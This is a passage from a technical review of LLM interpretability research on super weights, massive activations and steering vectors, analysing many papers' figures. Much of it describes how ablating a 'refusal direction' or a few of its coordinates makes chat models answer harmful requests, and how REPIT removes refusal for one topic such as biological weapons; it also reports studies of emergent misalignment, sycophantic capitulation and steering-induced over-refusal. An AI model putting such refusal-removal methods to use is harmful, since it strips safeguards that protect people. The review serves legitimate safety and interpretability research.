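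The claim that one coordinate controls the effect also needs some qualification. In ten ordinary sentences, Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token and measured the share of attention that token received in the next layer. The share stayed near 89% for every value from −2.5 upwards and fell to about 46% at −7.5 and below, so setting the coordinate to zero left the attention sink in place. Since ordinary tokens also have values near zero at this coordinate, something else in the first token's input must help to create the sink.

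A model can also develop massive activations without this kind of MLP block. In training runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 688 when each MLP block was a single linear layer, and to 637 when attention layers replaced the MLP blocks. In both designs, the large values built up gradually over several layers.

### How general are super weights, and does size identify them?

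Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the removal experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026). They set published super weights to zero in five models and measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
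| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Perplexity rose sharply in all five models, by a factor of 3,663 in OLMo-1B. OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy because a badly damaged model can still rank the right answer above three wrong ones.

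Subramanian and colleagues also checked whether the search depends on the prompt. They ran 1,000 WikiText samples through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine positions did so in every sample, and 13 in at least half. The nine are therefore a stable feature of the model, but producing a spike reliably doesn't prove that a weight is important. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, and zeroing those two is enough to break the model.

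Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the down projections of five further models: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B. In each model, perplexity changed by less than 0.2% and accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

It would be easy to conclude that these five models have no super weights. But the two groups differ both in the models and in the way the weights were chosen, so the comparison can't separate the two. Other evidence suggests different answers for different models:

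- Llama 3.2 does seem to have the fragile mechanism. Zeroing the massive activations of the 3B model ruins it, and the 1B model has the gating channel at coordinate 894.
- Gemma 2 9B may well have no super weights. Zeroing its massive activations does little harm. Oh and colleagues found that Gemma 2 models lost almost no accuracy even without the entire gate and up projections of the layer they targeted.
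- Qwen2.5 1.5B has a gating channel, but three neurons share the effect, so removing one or two weights might not be enough to break it.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence that Llama 3.2 is fragile. Qin and colleagues added noise to a prompt and measured how much the activation of each of the model's internal units changed. They then zeroed the units, starting with those that changed most, until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, zeroing four units was enough, and it raised perplexity on WikiText-103 from 13 to about 379,000. The paper calls these units neurons, but its percentages imply that the model has about 125 million of them, while its MLP blocks have only 229,376 neurons. The experiment doesn't show that zeroing a single weight would break the model.

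In a direct comparison, size was also a poor guide to which weights matter. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, scored each weight by multiplying its value by its gradient, which is the rate at which the model's error changes as the weight changes. This score estimates how much the error would change if the weight shrank by a small percentage. Zeroing about 1,500 weights with extreme scores brought Llama 3.2 3B's results close to zero on most of the coding, maths and common-sense tests. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size alone, or by gradient alone, did much less damage. Most of the weights with extreme scores were in the last layers, so they are probably a different weak point from the super weights in early layers.

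Super weights seem less common in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has many MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) traces the massive activations of Qwen3-30B-A3B to three experts in successive early layers. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a blog post from the company Ceramic AI, Wesel (2025) reports one super weight in each of the same three experts. Zeroing these three weights made the model incoherent. Three other mixture-of-experts models also had activation spikes, but they still wrote coherent text after Wesel zeroed the weights responsible. Some of those spikes had appeared with only one prompt.

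Training can also reduce a model's dependence on these weights. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B while randomly switching off its massive weights, less often as training went on. When they later zeroed the rows of the top three neurons, accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 72.7%. In a copy fine-tuned without this treatment, it fell from 76.1% to 40.3%. The protection was much weaker with a second fine-tuning method, where the treated model scored 47.7% after the same rows were zeroed.

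### Training only the important weights

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether a model can be changed efficiently by adjusting only a few influential weights. They trained OLMo-1B on 2,251 ARC-Easy questions while keeping every weight fixed except a chosen set. They compared the results with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a standard fine-tuning method that adds the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix. LoRA trains relatively few numbers but shifts every entry of the matrix in a coordinated way.

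| What they trained in OLMo-1B | Numbers trained | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| "Super weights" | 100 | 25.30% |
| "Super weights" | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| "Super weights" and their neighbours in the matrix | 36,864 | 25.59% |
| Random positions in the down projections | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| LoRA on the down projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% |
| LoRA on the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.88% |

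Guessing would score 25%, so training the supposedly important weights destroyed what the model could already do. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights improved the model slightly.

The result for random positions comes from a single run. Small differences in the table mean little, because LoRA on the attention matrices scored 66.88% in one run but averaged 62.90% over ten others. The fall to about 25% is far too large to be this kind of noise, and OLMo-7B had a similar fall, from 73.3% to about 26%.

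The most important weights are poor ones to train. Removing a weight shows what happens without its contribution, but a weight is useful for control only if changing it alters the model's answers on some inputs as intended, without spoiling the rest. A super weight mainly produces a massive activation, which acts as a constant. Changing the weight changes that constant, which doesn't help the model tell a question whose answer is A from one whose answer is B. Thousands of random weights, by contrast, connect to many different neurons, whose activity does depend on the question.

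Yu and colleagues found results that fit this explanation when they multiplied super weights in other models by factors from 0 to 3. A factor of zero destroyed the model, while a moderate increase improved accuracy very slightly.

This explains why training super weights might achieve nothing, but not why it does so much damage. Subramanian and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which a large weight produces a large activation, which leads to a large correction during training and so to further instability. They present this mechanism as likely but not proven. The trained weights changed by 8% on average and by 31% at most.

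It is also somewhat unclear which weights they trained. In their results, they describe the trained positions as the largest weights, but in their limitations they say they used the coordinates published by Yu and colleagues. Only two super weights have been published for OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the 100 to 8,192 trained weights must have come from elsewhere, most likely the ranking by size. The experiment is therefore good evidence against training a model's largest weights on their own, but weaker evidence about true super weights.

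The LoRA results don't depend on how the super weights were chosen. Applying LoRA to the attention matrices made the model better at the task without changing any weight in the down projections, including the two whose removal breaks OLMo-1B.

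## Is one direction enough to control a behaviour?

One direction is often enough to control whether a model refuses harmful requests, although other directions also work. There is less evidence on other behaviours, and for some of them a single direction has little effect.

The idea comes from Arditi and colleagues, who tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, they computed a difference in means at every layer and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, which gave them many candidate directions. They kept the one that did best on a separate set of prompts, judged by how well ablating it stopped refusals, how well adding it caused them, and how little the model otherwise changed.

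They then ablated the chosen direction on 100 harmful instructions and added it on 100 harmless ones. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Nonsense would also lack these phrases, so a second model judged whether each answer to a harmful instruction was unsafe. Ablation sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers, while addition made the models refuse harmless requests, including, for one model, a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

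Removing the direction did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic moved by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which covers misconceptions, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models.

However, one direction was not always enough. After the edit, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model answered 62.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but only 4.4% with that prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For Qwen 72B, the prompt made almost no difference.

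Arditi and colleagues describe their work as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the best direction. Since they kept only the best candidate direction for each model, their method couldn't show whether others would have worked too. They also leave open what the direction represents, which might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

### Other directions also work

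Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for further directions by optimisation instead of averaging. Their search starts from a random vector and adjusts it step by step towards the three goals that Arditi and colleagues used to choose their direction. On average, the resulting directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than the difference in means did.

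They then searched for whole regions of directions. Given N vectors b₁, …, b_N at right angles to one another, a cone is the set of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ zero or positive and at least one positive.

A cone formed by two perpendicular vectors is the quarter of a plane between them. To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective. This decline was steeper in small models, possibly because larger models have more coordinates (5,120 in Qwen2.5 14B against 1,536 in the 1.5B model) and so more room for separate directions.

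### Why both results can be true

One direction can be enough to control a behaviour even when many other directions would also work. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two coordinates is above 5. A harmful prompt gives (3, 3) and a harmless one gives (0, 0).

- Ablating (1, 0) leaves (0, 3). The sum is 3, so the model answers.
- Ablating (0, 1) leaves (3, 0), and the model answers again.
- Ablating (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), and the model answers.
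- Ablating (1, −1) removes nothing, because (3, 3) has no component along it. The model still refuses.

Every direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1) stops the refusal, so the working directions form a two-dimensional cone, but an experimenter needs only one of them to stop it.

Now suppose the model refuses when either coordinate is above 1, and that some harmful prompts give (3, 0) while others give (0, 3). Ablating (1, 0) stops only the first kind of refusal. Ablating (1, 1) leaves 1.5 in one coordinate, so the model still refuses both kinds of prompt. No single direction is enough, so the experimenter has to remove two at once. The number of directions that must be removed together measures how much of the activation space the behaviour needs, which the dimension of a cone does not, because it counts alternatives.

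In the first example, the two directions are at right angles but feed the same sum, so both act through the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found a similar case in real models, where a refusal direction was at right angles to the difference in means, yet ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that do not affect each other in this way at any layer, and called them representationally independent.

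Several such directions exist. Each one stopped more refusals than a random vector did, but each new direction had a smaller effect than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together worked better than ablating one, and it took four to do better than the difference in means. Refusal in that model seems to have several partly separate parts, and the difference in means may work so well because it captures some of each. The search may have missed mechanisms that work quite differently, because it trained every direction towards the same target answers, produced with the difference-in-means direction.

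There is also a purely mathematical reason for expecting many working vectors, which Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, set out. For a small edit, the change in the model's output is roughly αJv, where v is the steering vector, α its strength and J a matrix that describes how the output responds to the activation. If later layers ignore some vector u, so that Ju = 0, then

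J(v + u) = Jv

and v + u steers the model just as v does. The two vectors can point in very different directions.

Their experiments support this less strongly than the algebra does. For five traits, including politeness and sentiment, they compared vectors from two extraction methods in two models and found similar effects even when the vectors pointed in quite different directions. But they measured the difference between the two steered outputs, so two vectors that both did very little would also count as having similar effects.

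### How many directions must be used together?

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tried to measure this number directly. Let S(k) be the share of responses that change as intended and remain coherent when the experimenter uses k directions at once. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if

S(k+1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t.

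The definition requires that control improves, or at least gets no worse, up to t dimensions and then levels off, both when adding the directions and when ablating them. It also requires that t dimensions control the behaviour reliably, because an edit that never works gives a flat curve too.

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B with one, two, three and five dimensions. They studied two kinds of refusal. The first is the refusal of harmful requests that comes from safety training, which they studied with 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The second, which they call general refusal, can occur with any request, for example when the model is instructed to refuse everything. For this they used 200 harmless questions, each with a refusing answer and a helpful one.

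For each pair, they subtracted one activation from the other, then extracted directions from the 200 differences in three ways. K-means sorts the differences into k groups and averages each group, so with k = 1 it gives the difference in means. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the k directions that together account for as much of the differences' total squared length as possible. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average difference from each one.

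One dimension was enough to control safety refusal in both Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and extra dimensions added little. K-means, SVD and PCA all worked in Qwen, but PCA failed in Llama, possibly because it subtracts the average difference, which is the vector Arditi and colleagues used.

General refusal was much harder to control. In Llama 3.1 8B, K-means gained little beyond three dimensions, and ablating even five did not stop refusals. In Qwen2.5 3B, ablation affected refusals but made many answers incoherent, especially with three or five dimensions. Ablating the directions for safety refusal also did little to stop a model from refusing when it had been told to refuse everything.

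The five dimensions these methods extracted were not enough to control general refusal, but an optimised search might find five that are. The comparison between the two kinds of refusal is also imperfect, because one set of directions came from prompts and the other from written answers. And a model that declines because it was told to is following an instruction, so stopping it from declining may require interfering with instruction-following in general.

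Results from a different use of refusal directions also favour a single dimension. Steering a model towards some other trait can accidentally weaken its refusals. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a way to prevent this by removing the refusal-related part of the steering vector. In a test on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with a vector for power-seeking, removing one dimension preserved the intended effect best, and removing four or eight brought no meaningful gain in safety.

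### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse because a request is incomplete, exceeds their abilities or treats them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 0 would mean they were at right angles.

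Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma 2 9B made it refuse 92% to 100% of harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of harmless ones. Such high rates can hide differences between the directions, because almost any strong push towards refusal makes the model refuse everything. The wording of the refusals did vary. The direction from requests that treat the model as human produced refusals stressing that it isn't human, while the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

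To explain the similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite each activation as a few features from a large dictionary. The 11 categories shared a small core of features, and each category also had some features of its own. A direction can therefore trigger refusal through the shared core and affect the wording through the other features.

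Ablation gave less consistent results. Ablating a single direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 70% to 87% of refusals of harmful prompts into answers, depending on the model. Most directions built from a single category had far less effect. Ablating the main safety direction turned only 2% to 14% of refusals into answers, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that ablating it makes safety refusals collapse. Still, the result for the mixed direction suggests that one dimension can cover many kinds of refusal if it is built from varied enough examples.

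### Is refusal a special case?

Other behaviours also have one powerful direction, but the evidence is rarely as clear as it is for refusal. Wang and colleagues applied their test only to refusal. Studies of other behaviours mostly measure what a single direction can do, or how many alternative directions there are.

The closest parallel is a study of how models judge simple facts. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" were true, then searched for cones in the same way as Wollschläger and colleagues. The table shows how often ablating a direction from the cone switched a correct answer to a wrong one.

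| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

One direction was almost always enough, and the larger models had many that worked. The low figure for two dimensions in Qwen2.5 3B is probably due to a poor search, since a four-dimensional cone contains two-dimensional ones. The evidence that these directions represent truth is weaker. The ablation test used true statements, for which the right answer was always "Yes", so a direction that just made the model say "Yes" would also have passed.

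Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics too, which is called emergent misalignment. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports that ablating one direction cut misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1% in a version of Qwen2.5 14B fine-tuned this way, and ablating the same direction cut them from 20.2% to 4.5% in a version trained on dangerous sports advice. But a different vector, with a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to the first, also caused misalignment. The two vectors produced much more similar changes in later layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.42, so they may act partly through the same mechanism.

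In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed a subspace of several dimensions in the same model throughout fine-tuning. This lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. The experiment shows that removing the whole subspace is enough to prevent misalignment, but it doesn't show that every dimension has to be removed.

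A single direction has much less effect on a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, studied this behaviour in eight models and found no usable direction in any with fewer than 7 billion weights. In Qwen2.5 7B, ablating the direction reduced reversals by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablation had no detectable effect. They ablated only one direction per model, so ablating several together might have a larger effect.

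Sometimes one name covers several behaviours. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguished agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. In Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers (a similarity of 0.99) but nearly at right angles by layer 25 (0.07). Steering along one of the three directions had little effect on the other two behaviours. This separation may depend on how researchers build the direction, since the direction in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) overlapped about equally with the activations for sycophantic and factual agreement.

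The widest comparison is *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), which steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with one vector each. A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed each behaviour, out of 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 the model scored when a prompt described the trait instead. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't easily supply the knowledge an imitation needs. They didn't test whether more dimensions would help.

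## How much of a steering vector can be discarded?

One direction may be enough to control refusal, but that direction usually involves every coordinate of the residual stream. In three chat models, however, researchers set 85% to 96% of a refusal vector's coordinates to zero and kept most of its effect. In another study of four models, about half of the coordinates were enough. The second result is less remarkable than it sounds, because a vector of random numbers is about as concentrated as those four refusal vectors.

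### Rules for choosing coordinates

Let s be a steering vector with d coordinates, and let g_i be the gradient for coordinate i, meaning the rate at which the model's output changes as that coordinate changes. For a small edit, adding s changes the output by about

s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + s_d g_d

A coordinate contributes a lot only if the vector is large there and the model is also sensitive there. Cheng and colleagues compared four rules for deciding which coordinates to keep:

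- **Size:** keep the coordinates where s_i is largest, ignoring its sign.
- **Gradient:** keep those where g_i is largest, whatever the value of s_i.
- **Indirect effect:** keep those where the product s_i g_i is largest, again ignoring its sign.
- **Random:** keep coordinates at random.

The first three rules can each keep a different coordinate. With s = (6, 2, 4) and g = (0.1, 3, 2), the products are 0.6, 6 and 8. If only one coordinate is kept, the size rule keeps the first, the gradient rule the second and the indirect-effect rule the third.

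Cheng and colleagues took gradients of the model's preference for the next token it would choose with steering over the one it would choose without. A model's response to a large edit isn't linear, so they averaged each gradient over ten strengths of the vector. They calculated these gradients on prompts from two of the test sets that they later used for scoring. They didn't use a third test set, StrongReject, to choose coordinates, so it is the fairest test of the pruned vectors.

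"Pruning" can also mean discarding training data. In *SAFESTEER*, Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025) build steering vectors from the difference in activations between harmful and harmless texts. For their "pruned" version, they discard the pairs of texts whose difference is shorter than the median and average the rest. They reason that a short difference suggests the model barely separates the harm from the topic. Pruning removes half of the training pairs, but the resulting vector still has a value in every coordinate, so the 50% can't be compared with the percentages in the rest of this discussion.

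### Pruning refusal vectors in three models

Cheng and colleagues pruned refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They applied each vector at one layer and every token, subtracting it to switch refusals off and adding it to cause them. The table shows the percentage of harmful StrongReject requests that Llama 3.2 3B answered after they subtracted its difference-in-means vector. Without steering, it answered 3.5%.

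| Coordinates kept | By gradient | By indirect effect | By size | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| 48.2% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| 16.5% | 82.4% | 85.3% | 85.9% | 67.4% |
| 3.8% | 82.7% | 83.1% | 75.7% | 28.1% |
| 0.7% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 26.2% | 37.7% |
| 0.3% (nine coordinates) | 82.7% | 64.2% | 10.9% | 13.1% |

The choice of rule makes no difference until about half of the coordinates are discarded. After that, the random rule fails first, then the size rule, then the indirect-effect rule. With the gradient rule, keeping just nine of the 3,072 coordinates loses only about 5% of the full vector's effect. The individual figures are somewhat noisy, since the random rule did better with 0.7% of the coordinates than with 3.8%.

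Cheng and colleagues estimate that the gradient and indirect-effect rules can discard up to about 85% of the coordinates in Gemma 2 2B, 96% in Llama 3.2 3B and 88% in Qwen3 8B while keeping most of the effect. The Gemma and Llama figures are averages over three kinds of steering vector. Discarding the smallest coordinates works up to about 80%, and discarding coordinates at random works up to about 40%.

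The nine-coordinate vector works in only one direction. The next table shows both uses of the difference-in-means vectors, pruned by gradient.

| Model | Coordinates kept | Harmful requests answered (vector subtracted) | Harmless requests refused (vector added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 85.0% | 100% |
| | 16.3% | 83.1% | 99.5% |
| | 2.2% | 32.3% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 87.2% | 97.0% |
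| | 3.8% | 82.7% | 96.5% |
| | 0.3% | 82.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 88.8% | 98.5% |
| | 12.2% | 86.3% | 100% |
| | 0.6% | 54.6% | 4.0% |

Nine coordinates can switch refusal off in Llama 3.2 3B, but they can't cause it. About 117 coordinates (3.8%) were enough to do both. Random subsets can also be one-sided. With a random sixth of the coordinates, the same model still answered 67.4% of harmful requests when the vector was subtracted, but refused only 22% of harmless ones when it was added. Gemma 2 2B showed the reverse pattern. With a random 47% of the coordinates, it still refused 97% of harmless requests when the vector was added, but the share of harmful requests it answered when the vector was subtracted fell to 60.1%.

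The nine-coordinate result is also the most extreme in the study. For two other kinds of refusal vector in the same model, the gradient rule gave 69.3% with about 12 coordinates and 52.1% with about 18. In Gemma 2 2B, about 18 coordinates of the difference-in-means vector gave 25.2%. The figures of 85% to 96% are better supported because they hold for several vectors and for both directions of steering. All these results concern refusal, at one layer per model.

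### Different vectors, similar connections

The other two vectors came from training instead of averaging. One method adjusts the vector until the model assigns a high probability to example answers that show the desired behaviour. The other also uses undesired answers and widens the gap between the probabilities of desired and undesired answers. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, these vectors steered about as well as the difference in means, although the cosine similarity between any two of the three vectors was only 0.10 to 0.42.

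Cheng and colleagues pruned all three vectors with the gradient rule and compared the coordinates that remained. The sets overlapped more than chance would predict at every level of pruning, which they interpret as a small shared subspace that matters most for steering. But the gradient rule ranks coordinates by how sensitive the model is to them at that layer and ignores the vector's own values. That sensitivity should be much the same whichever vector is added, so the sets could overlap even if the vectors had little in common.

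The evidence for shared connections is stronger. For each vector, Cheng and colleagues looked for a circuit that reproduced 85% of the steering effect, counting only connections after the edit. For the difference-in-means vector, the circuit needed 900 of 8,790 connections (10%) in Gemma 2 2B and 16,100 of 195,865 (8%) in Qwen3 8B, close to the 11% in Llama 3.2 3B. Connections outside the circuit reproduced almost none of the effect.

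Vectors that point in quite different directions can act through nearly the same connections. When circuits for different vectors were compared in pairs, they shared roughly 90% or more of the smaller circuit's connections. A circuit found with one vector also transmitted most of the effect of the others, while random circuits of twice the size transmitted less than 10%.

Most of these connections don't change which tokens attend to which. When Cheng and colleagues froze all attention weights at their unsteered values, steering lost only 8.8% of its effect on average. Freezing the value vectors, which determine what each head passes on, removed 64%. The attention weights matter little because the experimenters add the same vector at every token, and a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, whatever the weights. Apart from the effects of normalisation, each head therefore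 multiplies the steering vector by a fixed matrix. An experimenter can drop any coordinate that barely affects the output of these matrices.

### Half of the coordinates, measured by squared length

Siu and colleagues ranked coordinates by size, but used a different stopping rule. For a refusal direction r and a threshold t, they kept the smallest set of coordinates S for which

sum of r_i² over S ≥ t × ‖r‖²

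Keeping 95% of the steering vector's squared length took between 51% and 54% of its coordinates in Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2. Editing only those coordinates kept 97% to 101.5% of the full edit's success rate on harmful requests. Also restricting the edit to a subset of attention and MLP blocks kept 86% to 99%. The effect fell sharply only when the retained coordinates held less than half of the squared length. With about 10% of the coordinates, up to half of the effect remained.

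In Gemma 2 2B, the restricted edit did 1.5% better than the full one. Siu and colleagues suggest that the smallest coordinates add noise that weakens steering, but with 512 test prompts, a gain of this size could easily be chance.

Using half of the coordinates doesn't necessarily mean changing half of them. Directional ablation first measures how much of the direction an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the direction. In the main text, the formula applies the mask m, which is 1 for coordinates in S and 0 for the rest, only to the measurement:

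v′ = v − ((m ⊙ v)·r / ‖r‖²) r

This edit reads half of the coordinates but still changes all of them. An appendix gives a different formula for the code used throughout the paper, with the mask on the subtraction:

v′ = v − (v·r / ‖r‖²) (m ⊙ r)

This edit reads every coordinate and changes half of them. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear which version produced the main results.

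An example with four coordinates shows that the two edits differ. Let r = (3, 1, 1, 1) and v = (4, 2, 5, 5), so v·r = 24. Suppose we keep only the first coordinate of r, which holds 75% of its squared length.

- **Mask on the measurement:** the first coordinate contributes 12 to the dot product, so the edit subtracts r once. This leaves (1, 1, 4, 4), whose dot product with r is 12.
- **Mask on the subtraction:** the edit measures the full 24 and subtracts 2 × (3, 0, 0, 0). This leaves (−2, 2, 5, 5), whose dot product with r is 6.

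The first version leaves whatever the unread coordinates contributed to the projection, which varies between activations. The second always leaves the discarded share of the projection, which is 25% here.

At the 95% threshold, however, both versions close 95% of the average gap along r at the layer where it was measured, because r is the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. It would be surprising if a model went on refusing as before.

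Siu and colleagues also tried steering with only the discarded coordinates, which make up nearly half of the total, and got between 1% and 14% of the full effect. They take this as evidence that the retained coordinates have a special function, because the two sets contain similar numbers of coordinates. But the discarded set holds only 5% of the vector's squared length, so an edit restricted to it removes very little of the direction. The same would be true of almost any vector split in this way.

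### How concentrated is a random vector?

Whether 51% to 54% is a small share depends on the share that a vector without any special structure would give. Neither group provides this baseline, so we calculated the figures below ourselves.

A random direction in thousands of dimensions has entries that behave like independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Scale the entries so that their standard deviation is 1. The share of the squared length that comes from entries smaller than t in size is then

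∫ z² φ(z) dz from −t to t = P(χ²₃ < t²)

where φ is the bell curve and χ²₃ is the sum of the squares of three independent draws from it. For the retained entries to hold 95% of the squared length, the discarded ones must hold 5%. This gives t² = 0.352 and t = 0.593. About 55% of Gaussian entries are larger than that. The same steps give 44% of the coordinates for 90% of the squared length, and 12% for half of it.

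| Share of squared length | Gaussian vector | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4 Mini | Mistral Small 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44% | 40% | 42% | 43% | 43% |
| 95% | 55% | 51% | 53% | 54% | 54% |

The refusal directions are only slightly more concentrated than a random direction. The calculation shows that nearly every direction is this sparse, although Siu and colleagues write that an arbitrary direction generally would not be. A vector would need 95% of its coordinates to hold 95% of its squared length only if all its entries were the same size, which is unusual.

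Their data fit the Gaussian comparison. They describe the entries of each direction as roughly Gaussian with heavy tails, and count between one (in Phi-4 Mini) and eight (in Qwen3-4B) extreme outliers. They also found that the blocks that build up the refusal direction write their largest values to different coordinates, and a sum of many unrelated contributions tends towards a Gaussian distribution. These findings don't show whether the model makes special use of these coordinates, which they tested separately with random rotations.

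*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) applies the same count to the sparse autoencoder features that make up five steering vectors, for traits such as autonomy and persistence. Between 315 and 595 of the 16,384 features (1.9% to 3.6%) accounted for 95% of each vector's squared length, and 48 features accounted for half of the autonomy vector's. If the feature values were Gaussian, it would take about 9,000 features to reach 95% and about 2,000 to reach half. The vectors are therefore far sparser in these features than expected by chance, perhaps partly because the researchers used the autoencoder to build them.

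The baseline also helps to explain when pruning starts to do harm. If a pruned vector keeps a share q of the original's squared length, its cosine similarity with the original is √q. The largest 20% of a Gaussian vector's entries hold 65% of its squared length, so keeping only those gives a cosine of 0.81. A random 60% of the entries hold 60% of the squared length, so keeping those gives 0.77. According to Cheng and colleagues, the size rule and the random rule begin to lose much of the effect at 20% and 60%, respectively. Both rules may fail simply because the pruned vector no longer resembles the original closely enough.

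The results for Llama 3.2 3B support this. The next table combines the two rules and sorts them by the cosine a Gaussian vector would have.

| Coordinates kept | Expected cosine | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5%, by size | 0.77 | 85.9% |
| 48.2%, at random | 0.69 | 85.6% |
| 3.8%, by size | 0.48 | 75.7% |
| 16.5%, at random | 0.41 | 67.4% |
| 0.7%, by size | 0.25 | 26.2% |
| 3.8%, at random | 0.19 | 28.1% |
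| 0.3%, by size | 0.18 | 10.9% |
| 0.7%, at random | 0.08 | 37.7% |
| 0.3%, at random | 0.05 | 13.1% |

Apart from the 37.7% result, the success rate falls fairly steadily as the cosine falls, whichever rule produced that cosine. A large coordinate seems to matter here only because it preserves more of the vector. Qwen3 8B is a partial exception. The four or so largest coordinates of its vector still switched off 44.4% of refusals, although their expected cosine is only 0.11, so the vector probably has a few real outliers.

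### A correction with 100 to 200 entries

*REPIT* (Siu, Henry and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller number, between 100 and 200 coordinates, but that count applies to a correction to a steering vector, not to the vector itself.

Their aim was to switch off refusal for one topic, such as biological weapons, while the model went on refusing other harmful requests. An ordinary difference in means for that topic often weakens refusals in general. They therefore calculated vectors for 21 other categories of harmful request and subtracted part of what the target vector shares with them:

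corrected vector = v − αP

Here v is the target vector, P is its projection onto the space spanned by the other 21, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The correction is calculated in "whitened" coordinates, which even out the directions in which the 21 vectors vary most, and the result is then converted back. In five models, the corrected vectors raised the share of target requests that the models answered to 40–70%, while the share for other harmful requests stayed near 10%.

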